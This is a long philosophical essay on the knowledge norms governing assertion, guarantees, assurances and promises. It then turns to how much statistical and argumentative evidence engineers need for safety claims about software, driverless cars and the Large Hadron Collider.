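If asserting already required second-order knowledge, then on the KK account an asserter and a guarantor would need the same knowledge. David Sosa's *Dubious assertions* (2009) drew attention to sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know it's raining". They sound wrong, but the knowledge norm explains why less easily than it does for Moore's sentence about barking dogs. Unless the KK principle is true, someone can know that it is raining and also know that they don't know that they know it.

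Requiring second-order knowledge for assertion would explain why the sentence sounds wrong, but "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that I know it is" sounds no better, so we would have to add another level, and then another. Sosa thinks this makes the knowledge norm's explanation of simpler sentences less convincing too.

The KK principle would solve the problem but undermine Turri's view. If the principle is true, nobody can know both halves of Sosa's sentence, but then guarantors need nothing that asserters don't already have. Fawell, in *Interrogating the Linguistic Argument for KK*, also doubts that the principle helps. Its strong form seems to fail for George, a door-to-door salesman who knows how many colours his vacuum cleaners come in but is too busy to wonder whether he knows it. The weaker form doesn't rule out knowing both halves of Sosa's sentence, because people can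 be in a position to know something, consider it, and still fail to know it, for instance if they believe it on the basis of tea leaves.

Martin Montminy defends the knowledge norm by considering a speaker who is asked, "Do you know that?" She can't properly answer yes without knowing that she knows, so he concludes that she can't defend her assertion. But people often defend an assertion adequately by saying "I think so" and giving their reasons. Also, if Turri is right, a speaker who answers "Yes, I know" represents herself as having the authority to guarantee, so Montminy would be requiring everyone who asserts something to be ready to guarantee it. Assertion shouldn't require that, just as a student can conjecture that he has passed an exam without being ready to assert it.

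Benton points out in *Dubious Objections from Iterated Conjunctions* that Sosa's sentence isn't always so bad. Suppose a baseball fan knows that the Giants won the 1954 World Series, but a friend disagrees. The fan may lose confidence that he knows it while remaining quite confident that they won. He could then say, a little clumsily, "The Giants won in '54, but I don't know whether I know that." He could not say "The Giants won in '54, but I don't know that they did." On Turri's view, the fan who says the first sentence may simply be making clear that he is asserting that the Giants won, not guaranteeing it.

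Benton blames the speaker's carelessness when Sosa's sentence does sound wrong. A speaker can satisfy the knowledge norm without reasonably believing that she does, but she is then taking a risk, and in Sosa's sentence she admits it. Fawell thinks this explanation is incomplete, because a person who says "I don't know whether I know" need not have suspended judgement. He proposes that people should assert something only if they believe that they know it. Read strictly, his rule would prevent George from telling customers about the colours until he had formed a belief about his own knowledge, which seems excessive.

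On either view, a guarantor would have to know what an asserter need only believe, so the two acts would still differ, though by less than Turri suggests. A proposal by Simon Goldstein would shrink the difference further. He holds that if people know that they don't know that they know something, then they don't know it. A husband who realised that he couldn't meet the KK account's requirement for guaranteeing that the door was locked would then be unable to assert it either.

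### Absolute guarantees

An absolute guarantee stakes more credibility than an ordinary one, so by Turri's premise it has a stricter norm. If an ordinary guarantor needs to know that she knows, an absolute guarantor might need to know that she knows that she knows, and a more emphatic guarantee would require a further level of knowledge. The operator with the gauge could never reach a twentieth level, even if the platform were empty.

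In *Promises to keep*, Turri avoids this regress by saying that reflective knowledge comes in degrees. Extra levels improve it, but so do broader and deeper reflection, the ability to answer more varied and severe challenges, and more reliable habits of thought. Someone who wants to give an absolute guarantee can therefore improve her reflective knowledge by thinking harder about her evidence, without adding a level.

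But if a guarantor can earn the right to give a stronger guarantee without going up a level, it is unclear why an asserter has to go up a level to give any guarantee. Perhaps he just needs to know the thing better. Turri included knowing something better in his reply to the referee, and having overdetermined evidence is one way to know something better. For example, the nurse would do better to use a second thermometer than to reflect further on the first if the doctor asked her for an absolute guarantee.

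Philosophers who write about decisions face a similar problem. If everything people know has a probability of 1, they should apparently be willing to bet everything they own on any of it. *Decisions and Higher‐Order Knowledge* (2017) responds by connecting higher-level goods with higher-order knowledge, so that people need more than ordinary knowledge when they risk a great deal. Heil (2024) argues in *How to act on what you know* that this and other existing proposals either make the wrong predictions about high-stakes cases or face a substantial objection.

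### Testing guarantees directly

The experiments Turri describes in *Prospects and Horizons* are about asserting, believing and deciding, and none tested people's views on when somebody should give a guarantee. The closest is probably his study with Buckwalter about putting a claim in writing.

Turri says his work with Buckwalter suggests that the stakes don't directly affect how people judge assertions and decisions. This is awkward for his treatment of the door cases, which starts from the impression that the husband needs better grounds for saying "It's locked" when more is at stake. He could reply that high stakes matter only when they lead a hearer to challenge the speaker to stand by his words. Turri also says he has been unable to observe connections between knowledge and any other speech act like those he finds with assertion. The evidence for the KK account is therefore mostly his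 2013 argument and its intuitive appeal.

Researchers could run a direct test by asking people whether the nurse and the boy should give their guarantees. They could also tell two versions of the holiday story, one with the burglaries but no faulty bolt and one with the faulty bolt but no burglaries. The stories would have to make clear that nobody was offering a refund, since participants might otherwise approve of a guarantee because the guarantor could afford to pay.

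## Rival accounts of assurances, guarantees and promises, 2013 to the present

Turri thought that people already need knowledge to assert a claim, so he looked for a stronger requirement for guaranteeing it. In *Assurance* (2013), Krista Lawlor holds that people need only some reason to think a claim true in order to assert it, but need conclusive reasons to assure someone else of it. For her, having conclusive reasons for a true claim is knowing it, so a person who gives this kind of guarantee needs only knowledge. Anyone persuaded by the experiments that people may assert false claims when they have good grounds for them can accept Lawlor's account without worrying about second-order knowledge.

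### Conclusive reasons

In Lawlor's terms, people assure others when they claim to know something and so give their word for it. An assurance lets the hearer stop worrying about how the claim might be false. Austin's footnote called "I know" an "unlimited" expression, but everybody makes mistakes, so it is puzzling that sensible people ever say it and that others believe them.

Her solution separates the meaning of "know" from the facts that make a particular knowledge claim true. Knowing something always means being able to rule out every alternative to it. But a statement is true or false only of the situation the speaker is talking about. Suppose a spectator at a card game mistakes one of the players, Abby, for Claire and says "Claire has the ace of hearts." Even if Claire is holding the ace of hearts at another table, his statement isn't true, because he was talking about the game in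 front of him.

Claims of knowledge work the same way. Alice sees a large bird above a lake, and Ben assures her that it is an osprey, pointing to its white markings. If the alternatives in this situation are a heron, a hawk and a kingfisher, Ben knows that it is an osprey, because the markings rule out all three. He can say so without claiming to have ruled out every other bird and every trick of the light imaginable.

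The markings don't rule out a convincing decoy left by a hunter. Lawlor accepts that Ben may know that the bird is an osprey without knowing that it isn't a decoy, although no osprey is a decoy. If Alice asks about decoys, she brings new alternatives into the conversation, and Ben needs more evidence to answer her. This account protects Ben from far-fetched objections, but it also means that Alice gets a weaker assurance if she doesn't know what to ask.

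### Who decides what is reasonable

On Lawlor's account, an alternative is relevant if a reasonable person considering the situation would want it ruled out before claiming to know. She takes the reasonable person from the law, an imaginary figure who is physically and mentally normal, knows what people ordinarily know, and weighs evidence and precautions impartially. She arrives at this standard by comparing assurances with promises. Someone who promises to deliver a parcel on Friday relieves the customer of all worry, but nobody holds him responsible for every conceivable mishap.

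Speakers often don't know what depends on a claim, so they can normally rely on their own sense of what is reasonable. Ben can't be expected to guess that Alice needs one more species to complete the list of birds she has seen. Lawlor says that if Alice's life depends on the answer, it is up to her to tell him.

The wife's remark about the bolt before the holiday raised an alternative that any reasonable person would then have wanted ruled out. Her husband couldn't rule it out from memory, so he lacked conclusive reasons. Lawlor can therefore explain why he went back to the door without appealing to a second level of knowledge. She can also explain why Turri drove off without checking when his own wife mentioned burglaries but no faulty bolt. The drawback, which DeRose's account shares, is that the husband can no longer truly say that he knows, although he has lost none of his evidence.

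The standard is harder to apply when the speaker is an expert. Suppose a locksmith has read that a certain lock sticks in hard frost. A person with only ordinary knowledge wouldn't think to ask about frost, but it would be absurd if the locksmith could ignore it for that reason. Lawlor could reply that a reasonable person in the locksmith's position would want frost ruled out, much as courts judge a surgeon by what competent surgeons do. But then the profession sets the standard, and customers can't tell whether it is worrying about the right things. If a whole trade overlooks a danger, its members could all give false assurances for reasons that count as conclusive.

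A review of Lawlor's *Assurance* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions the book's claim that people who give assurances present their reasons as good enough for anyone. Parents and experts often say "I know, just leave it at that" to avoid giving reasons. Other people say "I know" because their reasons are hard to put into words, as when those reasons depend on a trained eye. The reviewer also doubts that Lawlor has separated assuring from asserting, since anyone who asserts something takes some responsibility for defending it.

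Turri used surveys to look for a difference between assurances and plain statements. Some participants read stories in which a speaker said "I know" or "I assure you", and others read the same stories with a plain statement, for instance about whether some leftovers were safe to eat. He asked whether the listener should recognise that the speaker might change their mind, and the two groups' average answers didn't differ. Lawlor, in *Replies to Leite, Turri, and Gerken*, objects that people can give assurances with plain statements and can say "I know" without giving one, so the two groups may have been judging the same act. The stories also didn't mention the speaker's grounds. These criticisms are fair, but her theory still has little experimental support. She recommends showing each participant several stories in which the speaker has definite grounds and is clearly giving an assurance.

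### Guaranteeing a toaster

The shop that refunds the price of failed locks fits awkwardly into both Turri's theory and Lawlor's, because it knows that some of its locks will fail. Paterson (2022), in *Trusting on Another's Say-So*, has a definition that suits it better. A person guarantees something to someone else, for a given use, if the guarantor:

- asserts that the thing may be relied on for that use, and
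- commits to compensating the other person appropriately if it fails in that use.

A manufacturer who guarantees a toaster says that people can rely on it to make toast and undertakes to compensate them appropriately if they can't. "Appropriately" means in proportion to the harm, so the manufacturer owes more to a customer whose kitchen burns down than to one whose toaster doesn't heat up. The guarantee doesn't cover using the toaster for other purposes. Manufacturers can also guarantee facts, such as that an inspector has examined the toaster.

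Paterson observes that a guarantee is an odd sort of commitment, because a sincere guarantor neither wants nor expects to carry it out. It still affects the customer's decision. The offer to pay is evidence that the toaster is reliable, since making it would be irrational if the toaster were likely to fail. The offer also reduces the customer's loss if the toaster does fail.

Compensation can substitute for evidence. Suppose the toaster costs £30 and is worth £40 to a customer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Without a guarantee, she gains £10 if it works and loses £30 if it fails, so she should buy it only if she is more than 75% confident that it will work. With a full refund, her only loss if it fails is the trouble of returning it, equivalent to, say, £5, so she should buy it if she is more than about 33% confident. The guarantee makes it reasonable for her to buy with much less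 evidence that the toaster will work, even if she has learned nothing about how toasters are made.

She may not have learned much from the offer either. If each toaster costs £20 to make, the manufacturer earns £10 on every one that works and loses £20 on every one it refunds, so it makes a profit as long as fewer than a third fail. The refund offer is therefore good evidence that the toasters aren't dreadful, but not that they are excellent.

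So far this concerns the customer's evidence, but the guarantor has also asserted that the toaster may be relied on, and that assertion is subject to whatever norm applies to assertions in general. It is easier to know that a toaster may be relied on than to know that it will work. Similarly, a shop may well know that a type of lock is reliable enough for a garden shed without knowing that the particular lock it is selling is sound. Paterson's guarantors therefore need only know failure rates, which manufacturers usually do.

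In a note, Paterson rejects Turri's requirement of second-order knowledge for guarantees in general, but allows that it may suit a strong kind that people give by saying "I know". The two theories conflict less than they seem to, since Turri mostly discusses people who vouch for a fact without offering money.

### When nobody can pay for the harm

Compensation works for toasters and flat-pack furniture, less well for heirlooms, and not at all for someone who dies. "It is quite hard to adequately compensate a corpse," Paterson remarks. The guarantor can promise to pay the family instead, which makes the offer more serious but doesn't reduce what the dead person loses. A promise of compensation is also worth little if the losses would be many times what the guarantor owns.

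If a shop offers a climber her money back should a rope fail, the offer barely changes her choice, because £80 is trivial compared with a fall. The guarantee gives her only the shop's assertion that she can rely on the rope, and whatever she can infer about the shop's confidence from its willingness to pay. A shop that would have to pay her family a large sum has a strong motive to test its ropes. A shop that would simply go bankrupt has a weaker motive, since it can't lose more than it has. When money can't replace any of the evidence that the rope will hold, the climber has to rely entirely on the shop's assertion, so she should ask how the shop knows.

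Paterson thinks people sometimes deal with such cases by vouching, a word she uses only for people, not for facts or products. A person vouches for someone by asserting, from personal experience of them, that they can be trusted in some matter, and by accepting a penalty comparable to the listener's losses if they can't. Suppose a woman going on holiday hesitates to leave her cat with a stranger called Sam. A friend who vouches for Sam puts the friendship or her reputation at risk, or might leave her own cat with Sam too, rather than offering to replace the woman's cat. Paterson thinks vouching becomes more persuasive as the stakes rise, because the friend risks more too.

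Paterson holds that nobody can properly vouch for a person just because someone else has. Austin, by contrast, thought that a hearer who has been told "I know" may say "I know" to others. Paterson's rule is safer when a lot is at stake, because it requires everyone who vouches to have checked for themselves.

Although Paterson says that nobody can vouch for a rope in this sense, the shopkeeper could offer to climb on it alongside the customer. His offer would convince her that he was sincere, but she would learn little about how good his evidence was, since a careless man who believed the rope was safe would make the same offer.

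### Whether a promisor must know

Turri and Lawlor both draw on Austin's comparison of knowing with promising, but Schmitt's *The Assurance View of Testimony* lists three ways in which promising differs from vouching for a fact. First, if someone offers to weed a neighbour's garden and the neighbour shrugs, there is no promise to rely on, whereas someone can assure a neighbour that it rained in Portland whether or not the neighbour accepts it. Second, a more emphatic assurance gives the hearer a better reason to believe it, other things being equal, but even a half-hearted promise binds as firmly as a solemn one. Third, an irresponsible promise still binds the person who made it, although an irresponsible assurance gives nobody a good reason to believe anything. So a promisor can have an obligation even if she was not well enough placed to take it on.

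In *Moorean Promises*, Beddor argues that people should promise to do something only if they know they will do it. His main evidence is that remarks like "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will" sound absurd. He gives similar examples in Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese, so the oddity isn't peculiar to the English word "promise". The judgements about these foreign-language examples come from only a handful of speakers, but few English speakers would disagree that the English examples sound absurd.

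As with Moore's sentence about barking dogs, one half of what the neighbour says is always improper. If he knows that he will walk the dog, he shouldn't say that he doesn't know, and if he doesn't know, he shouldn't promise to do it.

People also decline to promise by pleading ignorance. In February 1973, the North Vietnamese negotiator Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger to promise that the Americans would clear mines faster. Kissinger replied, "I can't promise what I don't know." Beddor thinks that not knowing would be no excuse if promising required only high confidence. Kissinger may have just wanted a polite way to say no, but the excuse could be polite only if people generally accept ignorance as a reason not to promise.

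"How do you know?" is often a fair reply to a promise as well. If a soldier promises to be home by Christmas and his wife asks how he knows, he can't reasonably answer that he only promised. Similarly, a man forced into a lottery whose winner dies can't properly promise his family that he won't win, however small his chance of winning.

Connecting promising with intending instead, as many philosophers do, seems too weak to explain these examples. A co-author can naturally say "I intend to finish by Friday, but I don't know whether I'll manage it". The sentence sounds wrong if she changes "intend" to "promise". It is also not enough for promisors to act as though they knew, which is how Mandelkern and Dorst explain similar sentences about assertions. The man in the deadly lottery could easily act as though he knew he would survive.

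Beddor's own explanation is that when people promise to do something, they also assert that they will do it, so promises inherit the knowledge norm of assertion. A neighbour who said "I didn't say I'd walk the dog, I only promised to" would baffle the listener. If this is right, critics of the knowledge norm of assertion can also attack Beddor's norm for promises. Austin would have disagreed with that norm too, since he thought a promisor needs only a belief about the future.

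### Promising despite real doubt

Berislav Marušić argued in 2013 and 2015 that people may promise things they know they might not do. Suppose a smoker's wife begs him to stop smoking. He wants to, but he has read that most smokers fail at first, and he has no reason to think he's an exception. Marušić thinks he can still rationally promise to stop. On this view the smoker must believe that he will stop, but his belief can rest on his good reasons for stopping instead of on the statistics. Whether he stops is partly up to him, so he isn't in the position of someone predicting another smoker's behaviour.

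Beddor replies that having a good reason to make a promise doesn't make it epistemically proper. Someone who is offered a million dollars to say that it will rain tomorrow has a good reason to say so, but still doesn't know that it will. The smoker's promise might help him stop, which could justify making it, but "I promise to stop smoking, but I might not" sounds as wrong from him as from anyone else. Other philosophers suggest that he should promise to try, which might disappoint his wife but would let her know what to expect.

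Alida Liberman proposed a different limit in 2019. She holds that people shouldn't promise when they seriously doubt their own abilities or willpower, which excludes the smoker, but that they sometimes may when the doubt comes from outside circumstances. Beddor tests this with Jesse, who is flying home on an airline whose planes are often late and whose mother wants to know when to expect him. On Liberman's view, he might be allowed to promise to arrive by five. Beddor thinks he should promise only to take a flight that is due at five. That seems right if his mother is planning dinner around his arrival, since a late flight would disrupt the meal as much as a delay he caused himself.

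Beddor offers readers who side with Liberman a weaker norm, which requires promisors to know that they will do what they promised unless something excuses them. A delayed flight would presumably count as an excuse. He has two answers for cases where someone promised in good faith and then couldn't deliver, such as a man kidnapped on the way to a recital. The man may have broken the knowledge norm but have an excuse, or the norm may require only a reasonable belief that one knows, in which case the man complied with it.

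### Beddor and Turri

Turri counts promising *that* something is so as guaranteeing it. When explaining Austin, he also says that saying "I promise to" do something guarantees that it will be done. If Turri accepts this himself, then anyone who promises to do something must know that they know they will do it, whereas Beddor requires only that they know they will.

Most of Beddor's evidence doesn't favour Beddor's norm over Turri's. People who know that they know something also know it, so anyone who breaks Beddor's norm also breaks Turri's. The neighbour, the soldier and the man in the lottery all lack knowledge, so their promises are improper on both accounts. These cases show at most that promisors need knowledge, not that knowledge is enough.

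A better test is a promisor who knows what she will do but has never wondered whether she knows it. Suppose a grandmother has met her grandson from school every day for years. He asks if she will be there tomorrow, and she says "I promise" without a second thought. Nothing seems wrong with her promise, which favours Beddor. Turri could answer that she would know that she knew if she thought about it for a moment. But his account requires her to have this knowledge already, which seems too much to demand before she answers her grandson.

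Beddor's reasonable-belief version of the norm comes closer to Turri's view, because it requires promisors to believe that they know. But a promisor who reasonably but wrongly believes this has complied with Beddor's norm, whereas Turri would say that she had no authority to promise.

### A boiler in winter

A heating engineer looks after a family's boiler. In October she tests it for leaks of carbon monoxide, which can kill people in their sleep, and finds none. She tells the family that it won't leak this winter, and it doesn't. Her detector is accurate, but she has never considered whether it is. She intends to come back every month. She might put her claim as "I know", "I guarantee" or "I promise". The accounts lead to the following judgments of her.

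| Account | What she needs | Whether she has it |
|---|---|---|
| Turri | To know that she knows it won't leak | No, because she has never considered whether her detector is accurate |
| Lawlor | To have ruled out whatever a reasonable person would want ruled out | Probably not, since a faulty detector is an obvious worry |
| Paterson | To be able to assert that the boiler is reliable, and to be committed to compensation | Perhaps, but she can't compensate the family for a death |
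| Beddor | To know that it won't leak | Yes, if using an accurate detector is enough for knowledge |
| Marušić | To believe, for good practical reasons, that she will keep it from leaking | Yes, as far as that is up to her |
| Liberman | To have no serious doubts about her own abilities or willpower | Yes |

Turri and Lawlor would both require her to go back and check the detector's certificate. For Turri, she must know that she knows what she is guaranteeing, while for Lawlor, she must rule out a faulty detector. The family would want the certificate checked whichever account is right.

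Suppose she has checked it and then reads that one boiler of this make in 10,000 cracks every winter, with no warning signs that an inspection could find. Those are the odds in Beddor's ordinary lottery, and he would say that she no longer knows that this boiler won't leak. Turri would have to agree if he accepts that verdict about lotteries. Lawlor's answer depends on whether a reasonable person would want the crack ruled out, and with people asleep upstairs, one probably would. Liberman might still let her promise, since the crack would not be her fault, but that would do little to help the family. On Paterson's definition, she could still call the boiler reliable if one failure in 10,000 is few enough. She could also tell the family the figure and advise them to buy an alarm.

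## How much evidence engineers need for a safety guarantee, 1993 to the present

A heating engineer can come back every month and tell the family to buy an alarm, but the makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signals have to persuade a regulator before anyone depends on their products. They often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra explain in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that developers make claims about the system and support them with arguments and evidence.

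A safety case for a lift might claim that it can safely carry eight people in an office block. That claim would rest on smaller ones: that the cable can hold them, that the brake works if the cable breaks, and that the doors can't open between floors. Tests and inspections would support each of these, and the argument would explain why nothing else is likely to hurt the passengers. The case wouldn't cover using the lift to move a piano. Unlike someone who just says "I guarantee it's safe", someone who presents a safety case sets out their grounds, so a regulator can look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the claim).

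Engineers often put a number on the main claim. The best-known requirement is for civil airliners, where each critical system must have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flying. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also mention a limit of one failure in a trillion hours for a processor on urban trains. Even at the airliner rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in any given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems. Littlewood and Strigini thought the airliner requirement reasonable but doubted that anyone could find out whether a computer system met it.

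### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing in every trial, whatever happened in the other trials. The probability that it gets through N trials without failing is (1 − p)^N. If this is below 5% for some value of p, testers who have seen no failures can reject that value with 95% confidence. The borderline value satisfies:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

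Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/N.

A locksmith who turns a key 300 times without the lock jamming can claim with 95% confidence that it jams less than once in 100 turns. This means that a lock that jams once in 100 turns would pass the test only about 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that this lock jams less often than that. If nearly all of the manufacturer's other locks jam more than once in 100 turns, the locksmith should suspect that this one passed by luck.

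To support a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, they would need 340 years. If they saw one failure, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made similar calculations at NASA, also in 1993. If a system has one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers with a single copy would expect to wait over a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Testers can speed this up for slow systems, because the number of trials matters, not the number of hours. If a program handles one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, they would expect to wait only about 16 days. But a flight-control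 computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed up its tests much.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask how confident an observer should be after seeing the tests. They calculated that an observer who starts with no beliefs about the system should, after T hours without failure, give it a probability of T/(T + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, that means a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving a million more. An observer who gives the system an even chance of surviving a million hours after the same test must have thought much the same before it began.

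Fixing the faults that testing reveals isn't enough to support a safety guarantee. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing testing nearly 12-fold increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody knows how serious it is until the software has run for a long time again.

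Engineers have other kinds of evidence besides testing. They can build a bridge to carry twice its expected load, but software has no obvious equivalent of load. They can also point to a good record with earlier products. If a company's methods have succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should put the chance of failure next time at 1/12, or about 8%. Mathematical proofs help too, but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would justify more confidence than testing alone, but nowhere near enough to guarantee a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

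The aviation standard that Littlewood and Strigini discuss recommends good practice rather than setting a numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters didn't trust any method of estimating such errors. According to *Design for validation*, the British authorities certified the Airbus A320 although their head of avionics admitted that they couldn't fully verify its software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that an international standard highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, although the standard also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants more evidence for AI safety claims when the possible harm is more severe, but doesn't think the aviation figure can serve as a numerical target for AI.

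British nuclear guidelines allowed only a more modest claim. Designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good they thought it was. If the plant needed greater reliability, they had to add separate protection. This seems the soundest policy, because about 30,000 failure-free demands would give designers adequate grounds for the claim.

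Some systems are extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but their owners learned how reliable they were from years of use. An aircraft's software may likewise be as safe as its makers say before anyone can know that it is.

### Road deaths and Waymo's mileage

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more dangerous. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. More ambitious claims require much more driving:

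| What the developer wants to show with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries | Miles for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

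Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, asked why the fleet should be so small. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. This is a fair point about cars already on sale, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the cars are safe before selling them.

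When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the 3/N rule would support only the claim that the death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate in 2013. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

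Waymo's evidence about more common events is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer involving serious injury or death, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller reduction when it studied about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall but did worse than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Police-reportable crashes include minor ones, so this result doesn't conflict with Waymo's.

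Waymo's figures also apply only where its cars have driven. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) observe that these are urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo notes that its comparison covers city streets, not freeways, in cities without much snow.

Most of the miles also came from earlier versions of the software. The 3/N rule assumes that the system doesn't change, so strictly speaking a new release has driven no miles. Waymo needs some argument that the new version is at least as safe before it can count the old miles. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, study how far engineers can rely on general claims of this kind when combining them with statistical evidence. Because passengers need assurance before they get in, Waymo has to rely on its safety framework and safety case to decide whether each release is safe enough, and uses the crash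 record as a check afterwards.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Since tests alone can't support the strongest claims, developers have to rely on arguments, which may contain mistakes. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* as examples of how badly a safety assessment can go wrong. In his 2025 talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said that expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong", and added that he wasn't talking about human wickedness.

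Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, considered how much an expert's doubt should weaken a claim. Suppose the claim is that an emergency shutdown system has a probability of at most y of failing when the plant needs it, and the expert has a doubt of x about this. The worst possibilities are as follows:

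- With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the system fails with probability y.
- With probability x the claim is false, and the system is certain to fail.

The overall probability of failure is therefore at most (1 − x)y + x, which equals x + y − xy.

If an expert has 5% doubt about a claim of one failure in 1,000, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 5.1%. Strengthening the claim to one failure in a million would lower the bound only to 5.0%, because nearly all of the bound comes from the doubt. To get a bound of one failure in 1,000, the expert could be 99.91% confident of a claim of one in 10,000. For a bound of one in a billion, the doubt would have to be less than one in a billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a long argument.

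The bound is pessimistic, since a mistake in a system's safety case won't necessarily make the system fail. Littlewood and Strigini had suggested a similar rule in 1993 for assumptions about how components fail. Engineers who don't know what would happen if an assumption were false can at least assume the worst.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a less pessimistic formula. They write X for the catastrophe's happening and A for the argument's being sound:

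P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report normally provides only one of these probabilities, P(X | A), which is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If a flawed argument is assumed to make catastrophe certain, the result is a conservative bound of about one in 1,000.

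One chance in 1,000 of a flaw is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on the arithmetic. Theories and models can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

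Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already written safety reports for an earlier American collider, including one that put the risk of a different disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was supposed to exclude.

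The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or other stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They allowed for this and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

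For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues assumed that at least the 6.5 billion people then alive were at stake. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would have to be below 0.00000015. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

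This is the weakest part of their case, because the answer depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. The flaw Tegmark and Bostrom found is some reason to think the number is small, since correcting it left the risk as low as before. But one lucky escape is little evidence about the next mistake. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, or one in ten thousand trillion trillion trillion. A figure that low can only be the probability of disaster on the assumption that the physics is right.

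Critics have also worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also admit that their own argument may be flawed. But even if there were a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

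### When a second line of evidence helps

Engineers often try to reduce this doubt by giving a safety case two argument legs, which are separate lines of evidence for the same claim. One might be a record of failure-free tests and the other a mathematical proof. This resembles Turri's suggestion that a guarantor needs overdetermined evidence, but engineers can calculate how much the extra evidence reduces the doubt.

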